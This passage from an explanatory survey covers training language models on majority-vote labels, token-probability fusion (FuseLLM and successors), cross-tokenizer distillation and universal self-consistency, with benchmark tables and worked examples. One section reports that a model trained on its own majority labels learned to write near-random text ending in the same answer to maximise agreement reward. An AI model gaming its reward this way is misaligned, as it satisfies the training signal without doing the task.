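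| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

After training, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single answers on AMC was more than 20 points above that of its original 16-answer vote. A model that only learned to reproduce its original majority answers could not have exceeded that vote's accuracy. Zuo and colleagues attribute the improvement to repeated voting, because a better model also produces better labels. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well when trained on majority labels as when trained on the correct answers.

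Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of middle difficulty, so something other than difficulty was limiting its score. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and the average length of its answers to them fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes the early gains of such methods to learning the right output format.

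### Why wrong labels can still help

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were widely scattered, and the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the total. So even when the label was wrong, most wrong answers differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0.

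Suppose a model gives ten answers to a problem whose solution is 9. Two answers are 7, one is 9, and the other seven are all different wrong numbers. The most common answer, 7, becomes the label. Seven of the ten rewards are right, because the seven scattered answers correctly receive 0. But both answers of 7 receive a 1, and the one correct answer receives a 0. The 92% therefore consists mostly of wrong answers that correctly received 0, and it is little indication of whether training reinforced the right ones. In Pool 2, where the wrong answers all agree, every reward would be wrong.

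TTRL depends on what the model already knows. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 45.4 points on the easiest level of MATH-500 but only 16.8 on the hardest. Training on AIME 2024 failed when Zuo and colleagues chose an unsuitable batch size or sampling temperature (which controls how random the samples are).

### Preferred and rejected answers

Self-consistency preference optimisation, which Prasad and colleagues proposed in 2024, pairs an answer that received many votes, treated as preferred, with one that received few, treated as rejected. It then trains the model on these pairs with DPO, as in the previous section.

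In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made new pairs at every training step. They sampled 32 answers per question and formed eight pairs, each with one answer that matched the majority and one that did not. If all 32 answers agreed, there was nothing to reject, so they left the question out of that update. On Pool 2, every pair would have Sydney as the preferred answer and Canberra as the rejected one.

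### Deciding which answers are the same

Before votes can be counted, a program has to extract the final answer from each response, and it can make mistakes. Mathematics models usually put the final result in a marked box, which a program can find. Shafayat and colleagues count only the answers from which their program can extract a result, and skip the question if there are none. Extraction is less reliable when models word their answers freely. An early version of Chen's grading program looked for the first letter in each multiple-choice response, and it misstated one wordy model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, compared with an average error of 5 points across all the models. Chen was grading answers against a key, but a voting program that extracted the wrong letter would also count a vote for the wrong option.

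If there is no short answer to extract, a program can group the texts by meaning with the mutual entailment test from the first section. Here is the effect on the Australian pools.

| | Vote on exact strings | Vote on meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool 1 | Sydney 2, three Canberra wordings 1 each | Canberra 3, Sydney 2 |
| Pool 2 | Sydney 3, two Canberra wordings 1 each | Sydney 3, Canberra 2 |

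Grouping answers by meaning corrects the result in Pool 1 if the test treats each text as a reply to the question. If it uses only the literal meaning of "Parliament sits in Canberra" and excludes that answer from the Canberra group, the vote is tied at 2 to 2. If it also excludes "Canberra is the seat of government", Sydney wins. Universal self-consistency, covered in a later section, needs no separate test because a language model compares the answers.

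Grouping also allows partial credit. EMPO, a method described by He and colleagues, rewards each answer with the share of the pool that falls into its group. In Pool 2, Sydney would receive 0.6 and Canberra 0.4, instead of 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.52, so Sydney's advantage is +0.08 and Canberra's is still negative, at −0.12. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in the main TTRL experiments, also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. With only two groups, this makes them the same as under the all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit makes a difference only when there are three or more groups, because it then gives a large minority a higher reward than a lone answer.

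Some tasks have no good rule for grouping answers, which He and colleagues list among the limits of voting. Medical diagnosis is simpler with a fixed list of options. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (Chang and Chang, 2025), language models diagnosed 1,500 cases from the symptoms alone. When they had to choose from 30 diseases, accuracy was 95–97%. When they could name any disease, they agreed much less often and accuracy fell to 73–78%. Free text was not the only cause of the drop, because a list also makes the question easier by narrowing the diseases a model has to consider.

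### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. An odd number of voters, at least three, choose between a right and a wrong answer. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Voting lowers accuracy if p is below one half, and adding more voters then brings it closer to 0.

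With five voters, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are, which has the probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If five voters err independently and each is correct with probability p = 0.6, the majority is correct with probability 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683. For p = 0.4, the probability is 0.317. If the voters all err on the same questions, the majority is only as accurate as a single voter, so at p = 0.6 its accuracy stays at 0.6.

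Free text usually allows more than one wrong answer, which can help the vote. If five independent voters are each right with probability 0.4 and no two give the same wrong answer, two correct votes are enough to win. The probability of getting at least two is 1 − 0.6⁵ − 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ = 0.663, more than double the 0.317 when only one wrong answer is possible. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) makes the same general point about open-ended reasoning, but also reports that models commonly concentrate on one wrong answer, which further samples then reinforce.

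For repeated samples from one model, the theorem applies to each question separately. Wang and colleagues, in their study of majority labels, divide the error of a vote into two parts. One is sampling noise, which arises when the most common answer in the pool is not the model's most probable answer. The other is bias, which arises when the model's most probable answer is itself wrong. With m samples, two possible answers and a probability of p for the correct one, the chance of the vote missing the more probable answer is at most

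exp(−2m(p − ½)²).

If p is 0.7, the chance that the vote is wrong is at most about 8% with 32 samples and 0.6% with 64. If p is 0.3, the same limits apply to the chance that the vote is right, and doubling the number of samples makes a wrong label more likely.

### Unequal voters

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that all voters are equally accurate, which is unlikely for models from different developers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an equal vote is the best rule if the voters have the same accuracy and their errors are independent given the right answer. If accuracies differ, each vote's weight should depend on the voter's accuracy, p. With two options, the weight is log(p/(1 − p)). A model that is right 90% of the time then has a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time has 0.41, so the better model outweighs five of the weaker ones.

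Ai and colleagues conclude that an equal vote is optimal for repeated samples from one model, since the samples have the same accuracy. This result assumes that the samples' errors are independent, which they usually aren't. Weighting votes from different models requires knowing each model's accuracy. Without an answer key, Ai and colleagues estimate it from agreement among the models' answers.

RLCCF, a method from He and colleagues, trains with votes from several models and uses a simpler substitute for accuracy. Each model answers the question several times, and its votes are weighted by how often it gave its own most common answer, so a model that is consistently wrong gains influence. Suppose that three models answer the Australian question ten times each. Model A always says Sydney, while B and C each say Canberra eight times and Sydney twice. In an equal vote, Canberra wins by 16 to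 14. With the weights, A's votes count 10 each and the others' count 8 each, so Sydney wins by 132 to 128.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Even models that aren't closely related often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined multiple-choice questions that two models both answered incorrectly. Across 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In another collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. In the smaller collection, accuracy mattered more than who made the model. Agreement was about 5.5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, and 2.2 points higher when the two models shared a developer.

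Accurate models agree partly because both know the right answer, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more capable models were more alike in their mistakes. Their measurements, too, come from multiple-choice tests.

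They also tested whether similarity matters in training by training larger student models on labels from smaller, fine-tuned teachers, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The students improved more on tasks where they and their teachers made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy. Each student had only one teacher, so the experiment doesn't test voting, but it supports choosing teachers whose errors differ from the student's.

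Choosing models of different origin is an unreliable way to find such teachers. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.0% of the time if they shared a pre-training lineage and 43.9% of the time if they did not. Chen found a higher error correlation within model families than between them, but the difference was small (0.53 compared with 0.46 on a mixed set of tests).

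Still, two different models are less likely to make the same mistake than one model answering twice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. By the formula for effective votes in the first section, 30 answers from the same model were worth about 1.1 independent answers and 30 from different models about 1.65, so mixing models added less than one independent answer.

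*Odds Law* (2026) proves that a large enough group choosing between two answers still reaches the truth when its members' errors are correlated, as long as shared influences never push their accuracy below one half. Correlation then only slows the improvement from adding models. The errors that remain however many models vote come from questions where a shared misconception misleads most of them.

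Such questions are not rare. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies discussed 1,754 questions and then voted. They split two to one on 39.1% of the questions, and the lone model was right in about a quarter of these splits, so always siding with it would be a bad rule. A later section covers methods designed to recognise when a majority should be overturned.

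### How training entrenches a wrong majority

A vote that only chooses an answer leaves the model as it was, but training on the result changes the next vote. He and colleagues derive the effect for rewards of the TTRL kind. Let p be the model's probability of giving the majority answer, and let β set how strongly training holds the model to its previous version. If one round of training ran to its optimum, the new probability would be

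p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The optimal update thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether the answer is right or wrong. If Sydney starts with a probability of 0.6 and each round doubles its odds, its probability rises to 0.75, then 0.86, then 0.92, while Canberra's falls from 0.40 to 0.08. Real updates go only part of the way to the optimum, but He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still approaches 1 as long as every update raises it and the majority answer stays the same.

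They also trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of using a vote. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, and on the other three it changed whether the answer was correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle under TTRL itself, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains a larger share of the vote in later rounds.

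Longer training can lead to a more general collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority labels for 17,398 competition problems. For the first few hundred steps, the model improved about as fast as it did when trained on the correct answers. After 400 to 600 steps, its accuracy on other tests began to fall, while the reward rose sharply. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns a high reward because samples that all give the same answer all agree with the majority.

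The amount of training data affects whether training collapses. With a smaller model, He and colleagues found that training on up to 128 problems was stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. They suggest that a model can fit a few problems without changing its general behaviour much, which may explain why TTRL worked on short tests. But a small set may not prevent collapse if the model's initial accuracy is very low. When Wang and colleagues ran TTRL on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, it collapsed for the two models that started below 1% accuracy. On 1,351 MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, TTRL reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 39.5% to 10.9%, although a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family improved from 72.4% to 76.1%.

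Another experiment shows that better test scores do not prove the labels were right. He et al. selected 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won more than 40% of the votes, and trained a model on its own majority labels for them. After 100 steps, every label was still wrong, so the model had not learned to solve those problems, yet it had improved on two other mathematics tests. A developer who wants a better general reasoner might accept this, but it would be a failure for someone who uses the labels to teach facts.

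### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their tests, so they needed real answers for only 1% of the training problems to choose when to stop. This still requires some trusted answers, which are not available in the situation considered here.

Another remedy is to collect the votes once, from the original model, and keep the labels fixed. In their experiment, this made training much more stable and gave about the same accuracy as updating the labels. Labels from several outside teachers are already fixed, so the student cannot earn a higher reward by changing the vote. However, the student still learns any labels that are wrong.

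Filtering by agreement removes some of these. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of the problems with the largest majorities. Training on them stayed stable for three passes through the data, and accuracy came close to that from training on the full set with real answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly accepts a majority answer as correct only under strict criteria, and also labels some answers as wrong to narrow the search. These negative labels could penalize a right answer that has few votes in the pool. Filtering also removes many hard questions, where disagreement is common, and keeps mistakes that nearly all the samples share.

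Wang and colleagues keep questions with weak majorities but train on them more cautiously. When the vote is close, their method puts more weight on the pairs that the model already ranks in the intended order, which limits how much the update can change. It matched or beat the best of three competing methods in 24 of 30 combinations of models and tests. On MMLU-Pro, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 53.6% to 64.7%, while TTRL lowered it to 46.0%. Wang and colleagues state that this deals only with sampling noise; without outside information, a large wrong majority looks the same as a large correct one.

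Rewarding novelty is meant to keep a model's samples from becoming too similar. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) summarizes the approach in its subtitle, "Majority drives selection, novelty promotes variation". More variety could give a rare correct answer more chances to appear, but that answer would still lose in Pool 2 as long as the majority selects the label.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes the collapse to the model producing its own reward from a single view of the data. It adds supervision from a second view and separates the reward from the current version of the model. This makes it harder to earn rewards through empty agreement, but a misconception that doesn't depend on how the question is presented would still be rewarded.

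A tool can provide information that the votes do not contain. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* checks answers with tools before relying on the consensus, so a popular answer that fails the check can lose to a less popular one. This suits calculations, which a computer can repeat. For a question like the capital of Australia, the tool would need to be something like a search engine, and the developer would then be trusting its sources instead of the vote.

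## Fusing token probabilities: FuseLLM and its successors

Voting on whole answers requires deciding which answers agree. Developers can avoid this by combining the models' predictions one token at a time. The result is a soft target, in which less popular continuations keep some probability.

### Word-by-word voting in speech recognition

Speech researchers combined systems word by word long before large language models existed. *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates* (Fiscus, 1997) describes ROVER, which merges the transcripts of several speech recognisers. It first aligns the transcripts so corresponding words share a slot, leaving a blank where a transcript has no matching word. It then takes the word with the most votes in each slot, regardless of the neighbouring words.

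Fiscus tested ROVER on five recognisers of conversational speech, whose word error rates ranged from 44.9% to 50.2%. Plain voting lowered the rate to 39.7%, and voting that also used each recogniser's confidence in its words lowered it to 39.4%. Voting could correct many errors because the recognisers made different mistakes. The best two had almost the same error rate, but in about 1,500 of 5,919 segments with errors, only one of them was wrong. Sometimes, however, the others outvoted the only recogniser with the right transcript. *MOVER* (2025), which presents a system for transcribing meetings, still treats ROVER as the conventional method.

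Voting slot by slot can produce a sentence that no system wrote. This is useful if each transcript has a different error, since the vote can remove them all, but it can also join parts that don't belong together. Suppose three texts are "2 and 3 make 5", "2 and 4 make 6" and "1 and 4 make 5". Each is true, but the most common entry in each slot gives "2 and 4 make 5". The risk is greater with language models that answer a question in free text, because they choose their own sentences, while speech recognisers all transcribe the same speech.

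ROVER also takes only one word per slot from each recogniser, even if the recogniser had several candidates. *Finding consensus in speech recognition* identifies this as a limitation and reports that using each recogniser's probabilities for all its candidates lowered the error rate by a further 0.3 percentage points. FuseLLM applies a similar idea to language models.

### How FuseLLM makes a soft target

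*Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) aims to combine language models of different designs into one, to avoid having to run them all at once. In its method, FuseLLM, the teacher models all read the same existing text instead of answering questions. At each position, every teacher gives a probability for each token that could come next.

These probabilities are not directly comparable, because the teachers split text differently and have different vocabularies. A program therefore pairs up the token sequences at the lowest total editing cost, so that "gets" in one can correspond to "get" in another. For each pair of positions, FuseLLM then matches the candidates for the next token by minimum edit distance, which is the smallest number of letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one token into the other. If one model gives "immediately"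 a probability of 0.03 and the other's vocabulary has only "immediate", the 0.03 goes to "immediate". An earlier method accepted only exact matches, so it ignored the probability of "immediately". Where the paired tokens differed, it replaced the whole distribution with certainty about one token.

To combine the aligned distributions, FuseLLM first computes each teacher's cross-entropy on the text, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the teacher gave to the token that actually came next. A low value means that the teacher predicted the text well. The MinCE rule keeps only the distributions of the teacher with the lowest cross-entropy. Another rule, AvgCE, averages the distributions of all the teachers, with weights based on their cross-entropy.

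The student trains on the text and the fused distributions together, with the loss

L = 0.9 × L_text + 0.1 × L_fusion,

where L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token of the text, and L_fusion measures how far the student's distributions are from the fused ones. This amounts to training on one distribution per position, with nine tenths of its weight on the actual next token and one tenth divided as the teachers suggest.

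### What the teachers added

The teachers were Llama-2, OpenLLaMA and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters, and the student started as a copy of Llama-2. Wan and colleagues trained the student for one pass through MiniPile, which has about a million documents and 1.8 billion tokens. They also trained Llama-2 on MiniPile without teachers, to separate the effect of fusion from that of extra training. They tested the models on 27 reasoning tasks from Big-Bench Hard, five commonsense tests and a coding test in ten programming languages.

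| Model | Reasoning | Code | Common sense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenLLaMA | 33.87 | 18.11 | 59.78 |
| MPT | 33.38 | 17.26 | 61.13 |
| Llama-2 | 39.70 | 14.63 | 63.76 |
| Llama-2 trained on the text alone | 40.44 | 14.83 | 63.86 |
| Llama-2 distilled from Llama-2 13B | 40.88 | 15.45 | 64.41 |
| FuseLLM with AvgCE | 41.04 | 15.39 | 63.98 |
| FuseLLM with MinCE | 41.75 | 15.56 | 64.56 |

With MinCE, the student scored 1.3 points higher on reasoning than the one trained on the text alone, and 0.7 points higher on each of the other two benchmarks. It also reached the text-only student's best reasoning score after 0.52 billion training tokens instead of 1.57 billion. These gains are modest but slightly larger than those from a single 13-billion-parameter teacher.

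AvgCE did worse than MinCE on all three benchmarks, and on common sense it was barely better than training on the text alone. Wan and colleagues think a weighted sum blurs the individual models' strengths. MinCE selects one teacher for each text instead of blending distributions.

The other design choices mattered less. Matching tokens exactly instead of by edit distance lowered the reasoning score only from 41.75 to 41.57. Adding only OpenLLaMA to Llama-2 as a teacher gave 41.00, and adding only MPT gave 41.16, so using both helped slightly more.

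On code, the student stayed well below two of its teachers. Wan and colleagues repeated the test with OpenLLaMA, the strongest model on code, as the student. Its score fell from 18.11 to 17.13 when it trained on the text alone and to 17.75 with fusion, so fusion recovered some of the loss but did not produce a student better than its best teacher. They attribute the fall to the small amount of code in MiniPile.

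### Choosing the weights without a trusted text

Both fusion rules require a text worth imitating, which a collection of documents provides but a pool of conflicting answers does not. Suppose the five models in the Australian example receive the words "The capital is" and assign these invented probabilities to the next token.

| | Sydney | Canberra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 |
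| C | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Normalised geometric mean | 0.61 | 0.39 |

If the text continues with "Canberra", C predicts it best, so MinCE selects C and the student's target for Canberra is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. If the text continues with "Sydney", A and B predict it best, and the target for Sydney is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A developer who takes the text from the pool has therefore already chosen the answer, and the fusion rule will favour the teachers that agree with it.

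Wan and colleagues also tested their method on answers to instructions, after fine-tuning the three teachers on different instruction datasets. GPT-4 gave the fused student's answers an average of 8.16 out of 10, compared with 8.03 for a student trained without fusion. This suggests that fusion can help with instructions. But the teachers assigned token probabilities to answers from the datasets, so the experiment does not test what happens when the only texts are the teachers' own conflicting answers.

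### Arithmetic and geometric averages

Without a trusted text, a developer can give every teacher the same weight. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of teachers:

q(a) = (1/N) Σ pᵢ(a), summed over the N teachers.

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the Nth root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms. The results then have to be divided by their total, Z, so that they sum to one:

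q(a) = (1/Z) × (p₁(a) × p₂(a) × … × p_N(a))^(1/N).

Three of the five models prefer Canberra, so a vote on their preferred tokens would choose it. Sydney scores higher in both averages because A and B are much more confident than D and E. Giving more confident models more influence makes sense if a probability of 0.9 is equally reliable from every model. If A and B are overconfident, they get too much influence.

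Even so, Canberra keeps a probability of 0.44 or 0.39, whereas training on the single text "The capital is Sydney" would push it towards zero. A student that matched the arithmetic mean exactly would output Canberra in 44% of random samples, and later training with better evidence could raise that share. It would still output Sydney every time if it always chose the most probable token.

The two averages differ most when one model nearly rules out a token. If A lowered its probability for Canberra from 0.10 to 0.001, the arithmetic mean would fall only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.42, while the geometric mean would fall from 0.39 to 0.20. A single teacher can therefore nearly eliminate an answer under geometric averaging. Arithmetic averaging lets a single confident teacher keep an answer in the target, whether it is a correct minority answer or a mistake that only that teacher makes.

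The choice between arithmetic and geometric averaging may make little difference in practice. In *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching*, Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti (2025) combined three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters after converting two of them to the tokenizer of the third. Across seven benchmarks, arithmetic averaging scored 60.8 and geometric averaging 60.6, compared with 59.3 for the best single model. They averaged the models' predictions at inference and did not train a student on the result.

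Equal weights also diluted the best model's knowledge where the three differed widely. On Chinese exam questions, Qwen scored 54.2 alone, but the arithmetic average of the three models scored 45.7. FuseLLM's rules reduce this problem by giving more weight to the teacher that predicts the text best, but a developer without a trusted text can't tell which teacher that is.

### What token-level fusion loses

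Edit distance measures spelling, which is a poor guide to meaning. If one vocabulary has no token for "unable", the nearest match could be "enable", which differs by one letter. In FuseLLM, such an error affects only the tenth of the target that comes from the teachers. It would matter more if the whole target came from their probabilities.

Averaging can also mix incompatible plans for a sentence. A and B each had only a 10% chance of choosing "Canberra", so if the five models' complete answers counted equally, A and B together would get 0.2/2.2, or 9%, of the weight in predicting what follows "The capital is Canberra". Token-by-token averaging with equal weights gives them 40% at every position. If they assign a high probability to "on the harbour" because they associate the capital with Sydney's harbour, the blended distribution could make "The capital is Canberra, on the harbour" fairly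 likely, although C, D and E would hardly ever write it. This is the same problem as "2 and 4 make 5". MinCE avoids it within any one text because all the distributions come from the same teacher, which may partly explain why it did better than averaging.

Answers that begin differently are harder to preserve. In Pool 1 of the Australian example, E's answer was "Parliament sits in Canberra". A soft target for the word after "The capital is" cannot include this answer, because its first word is already different. The target for the first word could give "Parliament" some probability, but if the text the teachers read begins with "The", the student learns nothing about how to continue a sentence that begins with "Parliament". A developer could teach the student all five answers by having every teacher read every answer, but this takes 25 readings instead of five, and the student would also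 train on the prefixes of the wrong answers.

Different wordings can also split the probability of a correct answer. After "The capital is", one model might continue with "Canberra" and another with "the city of Canberra". In the fused distribution, "Canberra" and "the" are competing tokens, even though both lead to the same answer. Because fusion works without grouping answers by meaning, it doesn't combine the probabilities of equivalent answers.

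### Better alignment between tokenizers

Much of the later research tries to improve alignment. Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion*, point out that FuseLLM maps each token to its nearest match without considering either model's probabilities. They treat alignment as an optimal transport problem, moving probability from one distribution to another so as to minimize the total edit distance between tokens, weighted by the probability moved. The total arriving at each token must equal the probability that the receiving model gave it.

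Suppose one model gives "immediately" 0.6 and "now" 0.4, while the other gives "immediate" 0.5 and "now" 0.5. The optimal plan moves 0.4 from "now" to "now", 0.5 from "immediately" to "immediate", and the remaining 0.1 from "immediately" to "now". FuseLLM would assign the whole 0.6 to "immediate". The new method keeps only the largest movement out of each token, so "immediate" gets 0.5. The method does this for each model's ten most probable tokens.

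With the same three teachers as FuseLLM, the student averaged 29.00 across six benchmarks, compared with 28.51 for FuseLLM and 27.90 for training on the text alone. On the reasoning benchmark, it led FuseLLM by only 0.07 points. That lead is smaller than the 0.74-point gap between two published scores for FuseLLM on that benchmark, 41.01 from Zeng and colleagues and 41.75 from Wan and colleagues.

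Zeng and colleagues also selected seven tasks on which FuseLLM had done worse than the original Llama-2. Llama-2 averaged 30.22 on them, FuseLLM 26.28 and their method 28.99. A student trained on the text without teachers averaged only 25.06, so the extra training probably caused most of FuseLLM's decline, though Zeng and colleagues blame its rigid alignment. Their method still chooses a teacher by how well it predicts the text, and MinCE again did better than AvgCE.

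Minixhofer and colleagues compare the probabilities of pieces of text instead of single tokens. If the teacher writes a word as one token and the student as three, multiplying the student's three probabilities gives a number comparable with the teacher's single probability. Nobody can compute the probability of every possible piece of text, so their loss distinguishes only between the piece that actually comes next and anything else.

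The student model, distilled from an 8-billion-parameter mathematics model, had 2 billion parameters and a different tokenizer. It averaged 53.3% on two mathematics tests when this loss was combined with ordinary training, and 51.7% with ordinary training alone. With FuseLLM's alignment by edit distance, its average was only 49.8%, so training on poorly aligned probabilities can give worse results than ordinary training alone.

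The two-outcome loss doesn't teach the student which other tokens the teachers consider likely, which is part of the appeal of a soft target. If the text says "The capital is Sydney", averaging the five teachers' probabilities would give 0.56 for "Sydney" and 0.44 for "anything else". The student would learn that Sydney is uncertain, but not that Canberra is the alternative.

Even when the text is aligned correctly, the student can be misled. Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025), in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, give the example of "111+11=12", where the next digit should be 2. Llama 3 has a single token for "122" and never splits that number into "12" and "2", so once it has read "12" as a token, it won't produce "2" next. A student that reads one byte at a time would therefore learn that the correct digit is wrong.

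Their algorithm calculates the teacher's probabilities under the student's tokenizer. The calculation is exact and fast when the student's vocabulary is a suitable subset of the teacher's. Otherwise, the exact calculation is too slow, and their approximation takes about half a second per token. They scored up to five candidates at each position, including the student's own first choice, so the target can include some of the alternatives.

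A Gemma student with 2 billion parameters started at 52.3% accuracy on school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell to 47.9% with ordinary training alone, but rose to 55.6% when ordinary training was combined with the new method and to 53.5% when it was combined with the two-outcome loss. Like Minixhofer and colleagues, Phan and colleagues used only one teacher in their distillation experiments, so neither group tested how to combine conflicting teachers.

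### Scoring the student's own answers

On-policy distillation needs no existing text, because the teacher scores what the student writes. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier*, made this work for a teacher and student with different tokenizers. They split the student's answer into the shortest pieces that start and end at a token boundary in both tokenizers.

In one example, the piece is the number 120, which the Qwen teacher splits into three tokens and the Llama student writes as one. The logarithms of the teacher's three probabilities add up to about −7.1, and the student's single value is −9.21. The teacher assigns "120" a higher probability than the student does, so training raises the student's probability, with the difference of about 2.1 as the reward. When the student has several tokens in a piece, the program divides the teacher's total between them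 in proportion to the student's log-probabilities.

The Llama student had already trained on 400,000 examples. On-policy distillation with 20,000 more prompts raised its average score on six tests from 35.1 to 40.7, compared with 35.7 with the loss of Minixhofer and colleagues. The gain was about the same as for a student that shared the teacher's tokenizer. On one of the tests, the multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond, the student scored only 1.5% before distillation, far below chance, which suggests a problem with the format of its answers. Without this test, the average gain is still 5.5 points.

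Niu and colleagues used one teacher at a time. If several teachers scored each answer and a developer averaged their log-probabilities, the student would move towards the normalised geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities. In the Australian example, that mean is 0.61 for Sydney and 0.39 for Canberra.

On-policy distillation is not limited to one opening, because the student could also write "Parliament sits in Canberra" and have the teachers score it. But geometric averaging would give a low probability to an opening that only one teacher favours. Suppose E gives "Parliament" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and the other four teachers give it 0.01, with "The" taking the rest. The arithmetic mean is 0.11, but the normalised geometric mean is only 0.02. A student trained towards the geometric mean would rarely use the phrasing, even though no teacher had rated it as wrong.

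### Why FuseChat-3.0 turned to preferences

Some of the researchers who developed FuseLLM later stopped combining distributions. In *FuseChat-3.0*, Yang, Wan and colleagues (2025) explain that aligning vocabularies and merging distributions complicate training and can introduce errors. They instead train the student on text that the teachers write. This also lets them use much larger teachers without storing probabilities for a whole vocabulary at every position.

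Their four main teachers had between 27 and 123 billion parameters. For general instructions, each teacher wrote five answers to every prompt, and a reward model trained to predict human preferences scored them all. The student first trained on the highest-scoring answer from any teacher. It then trained with DPO on a different set of prompts, using pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. Both answers in a pair came from the same teacher, because a reward model may give higher scores to one teacher's style, and pairs that mixed teachers would then train the student on style instead of quality.

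| Student | Before training | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5 | 43.2 | 47.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.9 | 44.7 | 48.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 52.9 |

These are averages over 14 benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the best answers made Qwen slightly worse, while DPO improved all three students. The largest gains were in following instructions. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.3% to 65.4%, but its average on coding fell by 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues did not train the same students on fused distributions, so the results don't show how much they gained by abandoning that method.

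FuseChat-3.0 also changes the source of trusted information, replacing FuseLLM's text with a reward model for general instructions, known answers for mathematics and tests for code. On the Australian question, the reward model could choose Canberra even if most of the teachers answered Sydney, provided that it recognised the right answer. If it gave the highest score to an answer from a teacher that answered Sydney all five times, both the preferred and the rejected answer would say Sydney. DPO would then train the student to favour one wording of the wrong answer over another.

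## Asking a model for the most consistent answer: universal self-consistency

A language model can compare finished answers without token probabilities or a program that extracts a short result. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put the whole pool into one prompt and asked a model which answer agreed most with the rest. They used this method, universal self-consistency (USC), to choose an answer at inference time and did not train on it, and nearly everyone who has tested USC since has done the same.

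### The procedure

A model writes several answers to the same question, eight in most of the original experiments. A program numbers them, joins them into one prompt and adds an instruction to select the most consistent response "based on majority consensus". The model replies with the number of its choice, and the program returns that answer unchanged. In the original experiments, the same model wrote the answers and chose among them.

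Earlier studies had found that language models often misjudge whether an answer is correct, especially when it involves reasoning. Chen and colleagues expected models to be better at judging whether answers agree. Judging whether "Canberra" is right requires knowledge of Australia's capital, but a model can tell whether most of the answers name Canberra just by reading them.

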